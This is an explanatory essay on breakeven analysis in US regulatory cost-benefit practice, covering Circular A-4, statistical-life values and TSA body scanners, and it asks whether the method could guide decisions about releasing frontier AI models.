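# Breakeven analysis for releasing frontier AI models when catastrophic harm cannot be quantified

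## Release decisions and the analysis regulators make before a rule

Breakeven analysis is a method for making a decision when one of the important quantities cannot be estimated. The analyst works out how large that quantity would have to be for the decision's benefits to equal its costs, then considers whether the true value is probably above or below that point. US agencies use the method for rules whose benefits they cannot estimate, such as rules meant to prevent terrorism. A newer question is whether it can also help with decisions about releasing an advanced AI model, when nobody can credibly estimate the chance or the size of a catastrophe. Answering that question requires some familiarity with both kinds of decision.

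A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer can release it, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The most open release is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. A restricted release might allow access only through the developer's servers, with filters on what the model will answer, or only for customers the developer has vetted. Some of these options are easier to reverse than others, because a developer can switch off a server but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

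Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Koessler (2023), writing on risk assessment techniques for AI companies, held that if future systems may pose catastrophic risks, the companies that develop and deploy them must take adequate measures. Many developers have written safety frameworks to manage such risks. But a company usually has a commercial reason to release, and it does not have to publish an analysis of costs and benefits first, as a US agency must before it issues a major rule.

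### What an agency must show

Agencies have weighed the costs and benefits of their rules since the Reagan administration. They now do so under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The *A-4 FAQ* from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explains that an agency must submit a regulatory impact analysis, a study of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives, when it expects the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm such things as jobs, the environment or public health. The agency sends the analysis to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews rules from across the government. President Biden raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million in 2023. President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing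 Regulatory Review*, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 8 September, again uses $100 million.

A recent example is the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), prepared for a proposal to loosen some requirements on oil and gas wells. The agency projects the gain in economic surplus from 2027 to 2050 in millions of dollars. It also projects the increase in emissions and qualitatively discusses the provisions it could not quantify.

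*Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports a criticism of this requirement by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center. They argue that the analysis gives little useful guidance on tax and transfer rules because it sets aside the distributional and fiscal goals behind them. The analysis excludes those goals by design, whereas it would include catastrophic harm if the analyst had a figure for it.

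Agencies also leave costs or benefits unquantified in ordinary rules. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, from March 2026, cites an OMB count of 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding transfer rules. Agencies did not quantify either costs or benefits for 11 of them. Benefits are missing more often than costs. In a study of education rules described in the same article, 71 percent of the analyses put a dollar value on costs and 4 percent put one on benefits. Courts have not accepted uncertainty as an excuse. When the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that it could not reliably estimate the cost of a mutual fund rule, a federal appeals court said it had to do the best it could, and guess if necessary.

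### Putting deaths and the future into money

OMB's instructions for this analysis are in Circular A-4, which has a 2003 and a 2023 version. In both, OMB tells agencies to express effects in money where they can, and to base the amounts on what people would pay for a benefit or accept as compensation for a loss.

To value avoided deaths, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies have used.

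The value of a statistical life is a sensible measure for decisions about guard rails, but a much shakier one for a catastrophe. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) confines the term to small risks and warns that it has no application to "very large reductions in individual risks". Multiplying $10 million per life by eight billion people gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure no longer measures what people would pay to avoid the loss.

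Analysts give less weight to later effects by dividing a harm *H* that falls *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate, to get its present value. A $1 billion harm fifty years away has a present value of about $34 million at 7 percent, $228 million at 3 percent, and $372 million at 2 percent. The 2003 version of the Circular told agencies to use 3 and 7 percent. The 2023 version set a default of 2 percent, according to the journal article *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the change from 7 to 2 percent could by itself multiply the weight of that harm elevenfold. The rate hardly matters for a disaster within a year or two of a release, but it matters a great deal if the loss includes everybody who would have lived afterwards.

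The legal scholar Daniel Farber makes the more basic point that discounting requires someone to quantify the future harm first, which gets harder the further ahead one looks. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) surveys the whole problem.

### Which Circular A-4 is in force

An agency writing a regulatory analysis in December 2026 is probably working from the 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4, which is 23 years old. OMB published a revision on 9 November 2023, and agencies began to apply it on 1 March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). Eleven months later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directs the head of OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the text of 17 September 2003. No successor seems to have appeared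 since. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, calls the Circular a durable framework that has served six administrations, but also thinks that the research had grown enough by 2023 to warrant a substantial update.

In its passage on breakeven analysis, the withdrawn version described an agency that can estimate the effects of a type of catastrophic event but cannot easily tell how much a rule would change the event's probability. OMB suggested that such an agency could show how much the rule would need to reduce that probability for its benefits to exceed its costs. The 2003 text also calls for breakeven analysis, also known there as threshold analysis, when important effects cannot be quantified, but it does not discuss the catastrophic case. After the reversal, agencies still have the method but no longer have an official example of how to apply it to the probability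 of a disaster.

The two versions barely differ on the most severe uncertainty. Both allow an agency to present scenarios without saying how likely each is. Farber criticised the 2003 passage in 2022 because OMB explained neither how to construct the scenarios nor what to do with the results. That criticism applies again now that the 2003 text is back in force.

Others had asked for much more. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) drafted a Circular amendment on catastrophic and existential risks, and an executive order that would make agencies report on them. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) urged OMB to widen the revision to cover such risks, including those far in the future.

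Executive Order 14192 also changed how much an unquantified benefit can help a rule. An agency that proposes a new rule must now identify ten existing ones for repeal and offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing costs. Only costs count towards the offset, so a rule's potential to prevent a catastrophe does not reduce it. The order does exempt rules on military and national security functions.

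### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

People call both a coin toss and the next century "uncertain", but the difference between them matters here. In the strict sense, a decision involves risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a casino does. It involves ambiguity when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their true probabilities.

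Farber retells the standard illustration, an experiment with two urns. One holds half red balls and half blue, and the other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the share of red balls in the second urn can explain this, because preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies an estimate below one half, and preferring it for a bet on blue implies an estimate above one half. People evidently dislike not knowing the odds, whatever they think the odds are.

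Under the standard theory of rational choice, that is a mistake. Farber thinks it may be a mistake only in the laboratory, where subjects can be sure that the urn contains only red and blue balls and that the experimenter will pay. Outside the laboratory, having two models of the same situation with completely different implications is a sign that nobody understands the situation, and both models may be wrong, as they would be if the urn also contained green balls. This is deep uncertainty, in which nobody can credibly defend a probability distribution over the outcomes, or the outcomes themselves are not all known.

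An analyst can always write down a probability, and some decision theorists hold that a rational person must. But it is hard to give a court, a competitor or the public a reason to accept that number over one a hundred times smaller. The same problem arises for the worst harms frontier models might cause. Farber lists runaway AI among the catastrophes whose likelihood is hard to quantify because nothing like them has happened before.

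### Three ways for a harm to escape the numbers

Saying that a catastrophic harm "cannot be quantified" can mean that its probability is unknown, that its size or monetary value is unknown, or that nobody has thought of the event. A method that handles one of these problems may be useless for another.

Suppose a developer fears that its new model would help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. The developer can use past pandemics to estimate the damage at least roughly, but it doesn't know how much the release would raise the probability of that damage. The increase depends on how many people would try, where they would fail without the model, and how much other tools already help them. There are no past cases to estimate a frequency from. In OMB's catastrophic example from 2023, too, the damage can be estimated reasonably well, but the change in probability is unknown.

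In other cases, the probability of harm is easier to estimate than its dollar value. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and everyone agrees that some government will almost certainly use the model to read all of its citizens' private messages. Analysts could count the citizens affected, but pricing the loss would be harder. In 2023, OMB included civil rights and liberties among the things whose social value analysts cannot properly measure by asking what individuals would pay, since they may matter beyond their effect on anyone's welfare. Human extinction raises the same difficulty in its most extreme form, as the $80 quadrillion figure suggests.

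A release could also lead to events that nobody has imagined. Any example can only be approximate, because naming an event takes it out of this category, but millions of copies of a released model, acting for different owners and responding to one another, might cause a breakdown for which no evaluator had written a test. OMB's 2023 list of reasons why effects are hard to measure does not include this one, though OMB did not present the list as complete. Unimagined events are also the hardest case for breakeven analysis, which solves for a missing number. An analyst can ask how probable an engineered pandemic would have to be before a release stopped being worthwhile, but can ask this about unimagined events only as a group, as "everything else that could go wrong".

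Regulators have used breakeven analysis with some success when the uncertainty was less severe. The Regulatory Review cites a 2015 rule in which the US Food and Drug Administration required food facilities to adopt preventive controls. The agency had estimated the cost of compliance but could not tell how much illness the rule would prevent, because outbreaks and deliberate contamination are too sporadic to forecast. It therefore calculated how effective the rule would have to be to justify its costs.

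Breakeven analysis was built for rules with unknown benefits, but the developer of a frontier model can estimate some of the benefits of releasing it, if only from what customers will pay, and cannot estimate the harm. The algebra is the same in both cases. But a useless food rule wastes the money that companies spent complying with it, while a harmful release may be impossible to undo, and most of the people it hurts will have had no part in the decision. These differences raise the question of whether the method can guide release decisions.

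## How a breakeven calculation works

Under the 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4, an agency doing a breakeven analysis works out how small a rule's unquantified benefits could be, or how large its unquantified costs would need to be, "before the rule would yield zero net benefits."

Suppose an agency is considering a rule with benefits *B* and costs *C* that it can express in money. If the rule also has benefits that the agency can't price, they must be worth at least *C* − *B* for the rule to be worthwhile. If it has unpriced costs instead, the rule is worthwhile as long as they don't exceed *B* − *C*. In *The Limits of Quantification*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) imagines a rule that would cost $500 million and make buildings accessible to people who use wheelchairs, with $450 million in benefits that the agency can price. The agency can't price the dignity of using a bathroom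 without help, which would have to be worth at least $50 million for the rule to be worthwhile.

Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, says such problems came up often there. Calculating the missing $50 million is much easier than judging whether the dignity at stake is worth more than that. A lump sum gives the agency little basis for that judgment, so it helps to break the amount into parts, because somebody may know something about one of them.

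### Solving for one unknown

Consider a rule meant to prevent some kind of disaster. The rule costs *C* a year. Without it, the disaster happens *f* times a year on average, so *f* is 0.02 for something that happens once in fifty years. Each disaster causes a loss *L*, which makes the expected loss *fL* a year. If the rule prevents a share *r* of the disasters, the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*)*fL*. The rule's yearly benefit is the difference between these two amounts, *rfL*, and it breaks even when

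*C* = *r f L*

(Here *r* is the share prevented and has nothing to do with the discount rate.) An agency that knows three of these quantities can solve for the fourth:

- *r* = *C* / (*fL*) is how effective the rule must be.
- *f* = *C* / (*rL*) is how often the disaster must happen in the rule's absence.
- *L* = *C* / (*rf*) is how bad each disaster must be.

Suppose the rule costs $100 million a year and the disaster costs $10 billion and happens once in 50 years. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so the rule must prevent half of it to break even. If the agency instead knows that the rule prevents only a quarter of such disasters, the rule breaks even if they happen once in 25 years, or if they still happen once in 50 years but cost $20 billion each.

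Sometimes an agency can work with the product of *r* and *f*, the number of disasters the rule prevents each year, without estimating each separately. At breakeven this product equals *C*/*L*. When the Department of Transportation restricted the use of hand-held phones by commercial drivers in 2011, it estimated the cost at $12.1 million for a year and valued a statistical life at $6 million. The rule therefore had to prevent about two deaths a year, however many deaths phones were causing in total. For a rule on loading and unloading tank trucks, the department solved for *r* and found that the rule had to prevent about 40 percent of the relevant accidents. It defended this demanding figure by citing published research and expert judgment. Sunstein lists both rules in an appendix, along with a 2009 rule on painkiller labels that had to prevent either one death a year for ten years or 476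 hospitalisations a year. The cost is the same in both versions, but the number of hospitalisations is higher because *L* is much smaller for a hospitalisation than for a death.

The formula relies on three assumptions. It treats *L* as the average loss, so the agency needs a meaningful average. It assumes that the rule prevents disasters outright, though many rules only make them less severe. It also treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad, though most people would disagree if they had to bear the loss themselves.

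### One equation and several unknowns

The breakeven equation can be solved for only one unknown. For the $100 million rule and the $10 billion disaster, breakeven requires that *r* times *f* equal 0.01, or one disaster prevented per century. If the agency knows neither *r* nor *f*, many pairs of values satisfy this, and the equation can't be used to choose between them. If it doesn't know the loss either, each possible loss has its own set of pairs. The table gives the share of disasters that the rule must prevent under two assumptions about the loss.

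| How often the disaster happens without the rule | Share to prevent if each costs $10 billion | Share to prevent if each costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 10% | 1% |
| Once in 50 years | 50% | 5% |
| Once in 100 years | 100% | 10% |
| Once in 500 years | Impossible | 50% |

To break even, the same rule might need to be only slightly effective or more effective than any rule could be, depending on the other two quantities. An agency that reports only one cell of the table has assumed values for those quantities without saying so.

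A rule cannot prevent more than all of the disasters, so *r* cannot exceed 1, and the rule can break even only if *f* is at least *C*/*L*. If the loss is $10 billion and the disaster happens less than once a century, a rule that costs $100 million a year is not worth it, however well it works.

The problem gets worse when the supposedly known quantities are wide ranges. Sunstein (2015), in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, imagines a rule to reduce the risk of a financial meltdown. The rule costs between $700 million and $2 billion, and estimates of the cost of a meltdown run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. To break even, the rule must lower the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 75 if we assume the highest cost for the rule and the lowest for the meltdown, but by only 1 in 73,000 if we assume the reverse. Sunstein reports that some people consider 1 in 75 speculative and a lot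 to expect of a single rule. Somebody who accepts the larger estimates of a meltdown's cost might find the rule clearly worth its cost.

A phrase like "reduces the risk by one percent" is also easy to misread. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is 4 percent a year. Cutting that chance by one percent of its value leaves 3.96 percent, while cutting it by one percentage point leaves 3 percent, a reduction 25 times as large. In the formula, *r* is one percent in the first case, and *rf* is one percentage point in the second. A rule's breakeven probability is a value of *rf*, so it has to be stated in percentage points or in a form like "1 in 1,000".

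### Judging the answer

Suppose an agency calculates that its rule must prevent one disaster a century to break even. It still has to decide whether the rule will do so. The 2003 Circular tells agencies to use professional judgment about how much unquantified effects matter, which gives them little guidance. Sunstein offers a more structured procedure.

Sunstein would have the agency look for bounds first. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and will save between 60 and 250 lives. At $9 million per statistical life, saving 60 lives is worth $540 million, so the rule passes even at the low end of the range. An upper bound on benefits can also rule out a regulation. If a rule costs $2 billion and the event it guards against would cost at most $20 billion, the rule needs at least a 1 in 10 chance of averting that event to break even. An agency that finds so high a chance implausible should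 drop the rule. Sunstein acknowledges that the benefits in such cases are only partly unquantifiable, because the agency knew enough to set a bound.

The lower bound must apply to the whole product *rfL*. The recorded cost of a past crisis can help set a lower bound on *L*, but knowing that a meltdown would cost at least $150 billion is no help if the rule might not affect the chance of one at all.

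Where the agency cannot find bounds directly, Sunstein suggests comparing the missing benefit with harms that already have a dollar value. The value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for most injuries short of death. The Environmental Protection Agency has valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000, and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. Dividing the total cost into units makes these comparisons easier. A $200 million rule to clean up twenty small ponds costs $10 million a pond, more than agencies would pay to save a life. If the same $200 million covered 200,000 lakes and rivers, the cost would be $1,000 for each, which seems far more reasonable.

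The choice of unit can also mislead, because an amount that seems trivial per use can be large over a year. When the Department of Justice required more space in single-user toilet rooms, it calculated that one part of the requirement would break even if disabled people valued the added safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit. For another part, the figure was about $2.20 a visit, which comes to $1,320 a year for someone who uses such a room twice a day at work, 300 days a year. Sunstein makes this point with a rounder figure, but still thinks the department's analysis was broadly sound.

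If bounds and comparisons both fail, the agency can only state the conditions under which the benefits would justify the costs, which Sunstein calls a conditional justification. An agency might say that a $500 million financial rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion crisis by at least 1 in 2,000, and admit that it doesn't know whether the rule would do that. Sunstein concedes that an agency that goes ahead on this basis is taking a precaution, following a hunch or simply announcing its conclusion. He defends the exercise because it exposes the assumption, so others can dispute it now and test it later. Some critics think he concedes too much for the method to be worth using.

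In rare cases, there may be no reason to prefer either option. Here Sunstein borrows two ideas from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The first, which she developed with Sidney Morgenbesser, is *picking*, which means taking one option without a reason to prefer it, as a shopper takes one of several identical tins. Courts would normally strike down an agency decision made this way as arbitrary, though Sunstein allows that a coin flip might occasionally be the best anyone can do. The second is *opting*, which means making a decision so large that it changes the beliefs and desires of the person making it, so that their earlier values are a poor guide to their life afterward. Sunstein sees something similar when governments make fundamental choices that put their basic values at stake and have no helpful numbers.

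### Prison rape and rear cameras

In Sunstein's simplified version of a US rule to reduce rape in prisons, the rule costs $470 million a year and at least 160,000 rapes occur annually. The agency does not know how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it tentatively values preventing one at $300,000 to $600,000. Using $500,000, Sunstein puts the breakeven point at 1,600 rapes prevented a year, about 1 percent of the total. But $470 million divided by $500,000 is 940, or about 0.6 percent. A breakeven point near 1 percent requires a value close to $300,000, the bottom of the agency's range.

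The slip barely changes the result, which is a point in favour of the method. Across the agency's whole range of values, the rule must prevent between 0.5 and 1 percent of rapes to break even. Even if the agency had valued preventing each rape at only $100,000, the figure would be about 3 percent. An agency can be very unsure of that value and still be fairly confident that a serious national programme would prevent one rape in a hundred.

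The numbers for the actual rule, from 2012, were similar. The Department of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* estimated that full national compliance would cost about $468.5 million a year, though the department expected states to spend considerably less because the law did not require all of them to comply. It calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented 1,671 of some 260,000 cases a year. Sunstein approves of the approach but thinks the department should have explained why it expected the rule to prevent at least that many.

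Sunstein also objects to one of the department's sources for the value of a prevented rape, a survey that asked members of the public what they would pay to prevent one. Unlike the studies behind the value of a statistical life, the survey did not ask people about risks to themselves, and it did not ask about prisons. Asking prisoners would not work well either. Because they have little money, their answers would understate the harm. Sunstein thinks the compensation courts award to victims was probably the best measure available.

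The Department of Transportation took a different approach in its 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars to keep drivers from backing over people. Congress had told the department to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million a year, with quantified benefits of $265 million to $396 million. Costs exceeded benefits on every estimate, by as much as $315 million a year according to *Regulation Review*, published by the American Action Forum, a policy advocacy group.

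The department justified the rule by listing benefits it had not priced. Many of the victims are very young children, and the driver is sometimes the child's parent. Disabled and elderly people are also at particular risk, and cameras make parking easier. These benefits support the rule, but the department did not calculate how much they would have to be worth together, so a reader of the final analysis cannot tell whether they close the gap. It had done this calculation when it proposed the rule in 2010, and had found that the unquantified benefits needed to be worth $65 to $79 per vehicle.

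Sunstein tries to supply the missing calculation for the final rule, taking the shortfall as roughly $200 million. He suggests that easier driving and parking might be worth at least $30 a car, which would come to $180 million for six million cars. (His draft has 60,000 cars, which would come to only $1.8 million.) He adds $45 million by valuing a young child's life at $18 million, twice the usual figure, based on research into how parents value their children's safety. Together these amounts would cover the shortfall.

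The result depends mostly on the $30 figure, and there is some evidence against it. Sunstein notes that a camera would cost about $45 for many cars, and that many buyers did not seem willing to pay that much. He replies that people may not appreciate the cameras until they have used one. That could well be true, but it means a rule about the deaths of children depends on a guess about convenience. The calculation at least shows where the disagreement lies, which the department's list of benefits did not.

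### From a rule to a permission

In both cases, the agency had to ask whether the unquantified benefits were large enough. A government deciding whether to permit something dangerous has to ask OMB's other question, whether the unquantified costs are small enough. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains in a footnote that if an agency knows a rule's benefits are $500 million but doesn't know its costs, it should ask whether the costs could plausibly exceed $500 million, and it has good reason to proceed if they could not.

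Suppose a company asks for permission to build a chemical plant. The plant would bring a benefit *B*, after subtracting all the costs anyone can estimate. It would also add a probability *p* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The expected harm is *pL*, so the permission breaks even when *B* = *pL*. The breakeven probability is therefore

*p* = *B* / *L*

If the plant is worth $500 million over its lifetime and an accident would cost $50 billion, the breakeven probability is 1 percent over that lifetime. If an accident would cost $500 billion, it is 0.1 percent. A larger possible loss, *L*, makes it easier to justify a safety rule and harder to justify a permission, so exaggerating *L* pushes both decisions towards caution.

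Both *p* and *B* are differences between one option and another. If similar plants nearby already create a 2 percent chance of such an accident and the new one would raise it to 2.5 percent, then *p* is half a percentage point. For an AI model, *p* is the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it, given other models and tools. The benefit also depends on the alternative. If a safer design would earn $450 million, the riskier design is worth only $50 million more, and the extra accident probability it can justify falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A developer that compares an open release with no release, when it could have chosen a restricted one, will overstate *B* and calculate a breakeven probability that is too high.

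Sunstein's search for bounds becomes harder after the reversal. An agency needs a lower bound on the harm prevented to justify a safety rule, but an upper bound on the harm caused to justify a permission. Lower bounds are easier to get from history, because a past accident shows that a loss of that size is possible but doesn't rule out a larger one. Comparisons have the same weakness, because an upper bound has to come from a worse outcome that has already been valued in money, and no outcome is worse than the worst catastrophe. Long experience can put an upper bound on the probability of harm, as it has for many industrial processes, but a new technology has no such record.

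### Who has to clear the bar

A ban on the chemical plant is itself a rule. It costs the $500 million that the plant would have brought and prevents a $50 billion accident that would otherwise happen with probability *p*, so it breaks even when *p* is 1 percent. Permitting the plant breaks even at the same probability, because banning and permitting are algebraically the same choice.

The practical difference between them is the default, meaning what happens if nobody can make a case. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any probability between 0.01 and 10 percent. If the company must show that the probability is below 1 percent, it will fail, and nobody will build the plant. If the regulator must show that the probability is above 1 percent, it will fail too, and the company will go ahead. The facts and the breakeven probability are the same in both cases, but whichever side has the burden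 of proof loses because the evidence is too uncertain to meet it.

For ordinary US regulation, the executive orders place this burden on the agency, which must show that a rule's benefits justify its costs unless a statute requires otherwise. Sunstein (2015) considers making this a principle, a "presumption of liberty" under which financial regulators would not act without a reasonable projection of net benefits. He finds it arbitrary when the benefits could be very large, since a lack of evidence that a rule would help doesn't show that it wouldn't, and people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds. But the same reasoning counts against automatically presuming in favour of regulation, because permitting an activity can also have large benefits that nobody has demonstrated.

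The law sets different defaults for different products. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can generally sell a new kitchen appliance unless the government finds grounds to remove it. Frontier models have mostly been treated like appliances, so someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is above breakeven usually has to persuade the developer, or persuade a government to intervene.

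## Terrorism rules: how many attacks must be prevented

An agency that writes a rule against terrorism can estimate the cost of equipment and staff, but it has little evidence of the benefits that would justify the rule. It has few past attacks from which to estimate how many would happen without the rule, and terrorists will look for ways around it. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, noted that security rules had largely not been subject to the cost-benefit analysis that agencies routinely do for transport, environmental and safety rules. By then, the Department of Homeland Security was using breakeven analysis instead.

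Analysts commonly choose one kind of attack, estimate its cost, and report how often the rule would have to prevent such an attack to break even. This frequency is *rf* in the earlier notation.

### Airport body scanners

Walk-through metal detectors cannot detect a bomb with no metal in it. On 25 December 2009, a man on a flight to the United States tried to set off such a bomb, hidden in his underwear. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, had begun installing body scanners the year before and later made them a primary screening method without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Judge Ginsburg (2011), writing for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that TSA had not justified skipping that step. According to the government's *Final Brief for Respondents* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), the court let TSA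 keep using the scanners in the meantime because stopping would have disrupted an essential security operation.

TSA published its proposal in March 2013. It estimated the costs but not the benefits, and cited a classified assessment as evidence that the scanners reduced risk. Economists scoring the proposal for the Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013) gave it 11 points out of 30 and complained that TSA had not even done a breakeven analysis, as its parent department had for some other rules. One member of the public also suggested a breakeven analysis during the comment period, and TSA added one to the final rule three years later.

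For that analysis, TSA (2016) modeled a passenger detonating a bomb on each of five types of airliner and assumed that everyone on board would die. It valued each death at $9.1 million, then added the cost of replacing the aircraft and of the emergency response. The scanners cost $204.57 million a year, averaged over 2008 to 2017 at a 7 percent discount rate. Dividing the loss from an attack by this annual cost gives the longest interval, in years, between prevented attacks at which the scanners break even.

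| Aircraft | Loss from one attack | Scanners must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.075 billion | 5.25 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1.305 billion | 6.38 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.434 billion | 7.01 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.791 billion | 13.64 years |
| Airbus A380 | $4.811 billion | 23.52 years |

TSA summarised this as one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years. The range comes entirely from differences in aircraft size, not from uncertainty about terrorism. TSA says airlines typically use the three smaller types for cross-country and popular routes and the two larger ones for international travel. For a bomb on an ordinary domestic flight, the rule would therefore have to prevent one attack every five to seven years to break even.

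The answer also depends on which costs TSA counts. The 2013 proposal put the annual cost at $295.56 million, so the scanners would have had to prevent one attack on a 737-700 every 3.6 years to break even. TSA later cut this estimate by almost a third, mainly because it had better records of the hours staff worked on the scanners. By the end of 2014, it had spent two thirds of the ten-year total. Anyone deciding in 2016 whether to keep the scanners should ignore that money, since no decision could recover it. TSA put the cost for 2015 to 2017 at $235.56 million a year, so the scanners would need to prevent one attack every 4.6 years.

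### What the scanner calculation leaves out

TSA counted only the direct losses from an attack. It acknowledged that people might be afraid to fly afterwards and that the economy would suffer, but had no figures for these effects, so it warned that its analysis understated the benefits of the scanners.

The losses that TSA left out may matter much more than the ones it counted. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013), Harper, Mueller and Stewart of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the full cost of a downed airliner at between $2 billion and $50 billion. They settled on $25 billion, including the harm to the economy and to air travel. With a loss of that size and TSA's cost for the scanners, the scanners would break even if they prevented one attack every 122 years.

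Some of the other omitted effects would weaken the case for the scanners. TSA couldn't put a price on the loss of privacy. Commenters also argued that intrusive screening makes people drive instead of fly, which is more dangerous, and some estimated that this causes 500 extra road deaths a year. TSA replied that the study they cited predated the scanners and covered other measures, such as screening all checked bags, and that it had seen no credible evidence that scanners discourage people from flying. That is a fair response to the figure of 500, but at $9.1 million per death, just 23 extra road deaths a year would double the cost of the rule.

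TSA also classified its data on how well the scanners work, so the public could learn how many attacks the scanners had to prevent but not how many bombs they were likely to find. Harper and colleagues proposed applying Sunstein's search for an upper bound on benefits, in which an analyst assumes that the scanners work almost perfectly and checks whether they are worth the money. If they aren't, nobody needs the classified data, because the scanners' true performance can only make the case worse. If they are, the agency has to look at the data.

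They ran their own version of the test with 1,800 scanners, more than twice the number in TSA's final rule, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a bomber who reached the checkpoint would have a 25 percent chance of bringing down the plane without scanners and about a 3 percent chance with them. They concluded that the scanners would break even only if the yearly chance of a successful attack without them was 22 percent, or about one attack every five years. They called this an "enormous stretch", since nobody had boarded a plane in the United States with a bomb on their body in the nine years after September 2001.

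The 22 percent is the yearly chance that a bomber reaches the checkpoint, not the chance of a successful attack. The scanners lower a bomber's chance of success by 22 percentage points, so the breakeven chance is their $1.2 billion annual cost divided by 22 percent of the $25 billion loss, or about 0.22. Only a quarter of bombers who reach the checkpoint would succeed without scanners, so the breakeven rate of successful attacks is about 5.5 percent a year, or one every 18 years. In TSA's terms, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 21 years. This is an easier target than TSA's for domestic aircraft, because the critics assumed a cost six times TSA's but a loss 17 to 23 times as large.

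The record of attacks does not show which side is right. If successful attacks would occur independently without scanners, at an average rate of one every 5.25 years, there would still be an 18 percent chance of none in nine years. At one every 18 years, the chance would be 61 percent. TSA argued that the lack of successful attacks was evidence for the scanners, which may have deterred people from trying. The scanners may well deter attackers, but one commenter pointed out that there had also been no successful attacks from US airports between September 2001 and the scanners' arrival.

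Several groups challenged the final rule in court, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had brought the first case. They argued that TSA had not properly considered privacy, the risk that passengers would drive instead, or other ways of screening them. Three D.C. Circuit judges rejected these arguments in a short unpublished decision, *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS* (2017). They found TSA's responses adequate and deferred to its judgment on national security. They did not mention the breakeven analysis. The D.C. Circuit (2018) later upheld TSA's refusal to reopen the rule.

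### Counting every kind of attack

A body scanner can be judged against an obvious scenario, a bomb on a plane, but some security rules have none. In 2007, the US government was planning to require people entering by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or a similar document. Better document checks might hinder a bombing, a shooting or a chemical attack, or none of these. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) therefore asked by what share the rule would have to reduce the total US loss from terrorism to break even.

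The total comes from a model that Risk Management Solutions built for insurers. The model combines dozens of types of attack with several thousand targets. Each combination has a yearly probability, estimated from regular surveys of experts about what terrorists want and are able to do, and a loss, estimated from physical modelling of the damage. Multiplying each probability by its loss and adding up the results gives the expected loss per year. The breakeven formula is the earlier formula for *r* with this total in place of *fL*.

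The government's preferred version of the rule cost about $360 million a year. The model's standard estimate of annual terrorism losses was 450 deaths, some 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion in property losses. LaTourrette and Willis valued a death at either $3 million or $6 million and used several methods to value injuries, which gave an expected annual loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. To break even, the rule therefore had to reduce terrorism losses by 7 to 13 percent. The required reduction was 14 to 26 percent if the threat was half the model's estimate, and 3.5 to 6.6 percent if it was double.

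Even this wide range may be too narrow. Harper and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million, counting the attacks of September 2001, which comes to about 90 deaths a year nationwide. The insurance model's figure of 450 is five times as high, although it covers only people at work. If the true losses were a fifth of the model's, the document rule would have to eliminate between 35 and 67 percent of them, a large reduction to expect from checking passports.

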